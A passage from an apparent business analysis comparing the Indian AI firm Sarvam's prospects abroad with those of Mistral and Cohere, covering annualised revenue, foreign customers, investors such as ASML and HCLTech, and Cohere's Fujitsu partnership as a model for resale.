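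Other parts of the product are tied to India. In June, Sarvam told ThePrint that it was improving Akshar, its tool for digitising documents, especially for Indian government papers. Work on Indian land records makes Sarvam harder to beat at home but does almost nothing for customers in other countries.

### Mistral and Cohere

France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere also train their own models and let customers run them privately, and both have built substantial businesses abroad. Their revenue figures are annualised, meaning a recent month's or quarter's revenue is scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this exceeds a year's actual revenue, so the comparison makes them look somewhat larger than they are.

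| Company | Revenue | Customers and partners abroad | Main ways of selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Over $400 million, annualised, early 2026 | HSBC in Britain, ASML in the Netherlands | Its own sales staff and engineers; open weights; American clouds |
| Cohere | About $240 million, annualised, end of 2025 | Fujitsu in Japan, LG CNS in South Korea | Private deployment; large technology companies that resell its models |
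| Sarvam | $4.8 million, FY26 | None announced | Its own engineers; HCLTech; Sarvam Circle |

Both companies have probably grown since. Mistral is the more striking comparison because it is only a few months older than Sarvam. Its annualised revenue rose from about $20 million to more than $400 million in a year, so a company of roughly Sarvam's size can become a large international business quickly.

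Mistral and Cohere also provide evidence that companies will buy AI they can control from a foreign supplier. HSBC agreed in late 2025 to run Mistral's models on its own systems, although Mistral is as foreign to a British bank as Sarvam would be. Cohere said in 2025 that private deployments made up about 85% of its business. These customers could have used American models but still paid for control, which supports Sarvam's claim that customers outside India also want to own their AI.

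But Mistral had advantages that Sarvam can't copy. A Dutch or German company can buy from Mistral and call its AI European, and both countries share EU law with France. India belongs to no such bloc. Mistral also had far more money. ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips, invested €1.3 billion in 2025 for about 11%, roughly ten times what HCLTech paid for a similar share of Sarvam. ASML wanted the models for its own products, so Mistral's largest investor in that round was also a foreign customer. Sarvam's is HCLTech, an Indian company that hopes to resell Sarvam's work.

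Cohere had to sell abroad from the beginning because Canada was too small a market to support it. The United States, the richest market in the world, was next door and English-speaking. Sarvam can put off selling abroad for years because it has plenty to do in India.

Cohere's partnership with Fujitsu is the closest precedent for the HCLTech route. Fujitsu invested in Cohere, and the two adapted one of Cohere's models to Japanese. Fujitsu then sold the model under its own brand, Takane, to Japanese organisations that wanted to run it privately. Fujitsu was selling in its home market to customers who had trusted it for decades, and few good Japanese models were available for private use. HCLTech would be selling an Indian model to Americans and Europeans, who have plenty of good models in their own languages. A partner more like Fujitsu would be an Indonesian telecoms company or a bank in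 Bangladesh that wanted a model in its customers' language and was willing to sell it to others.
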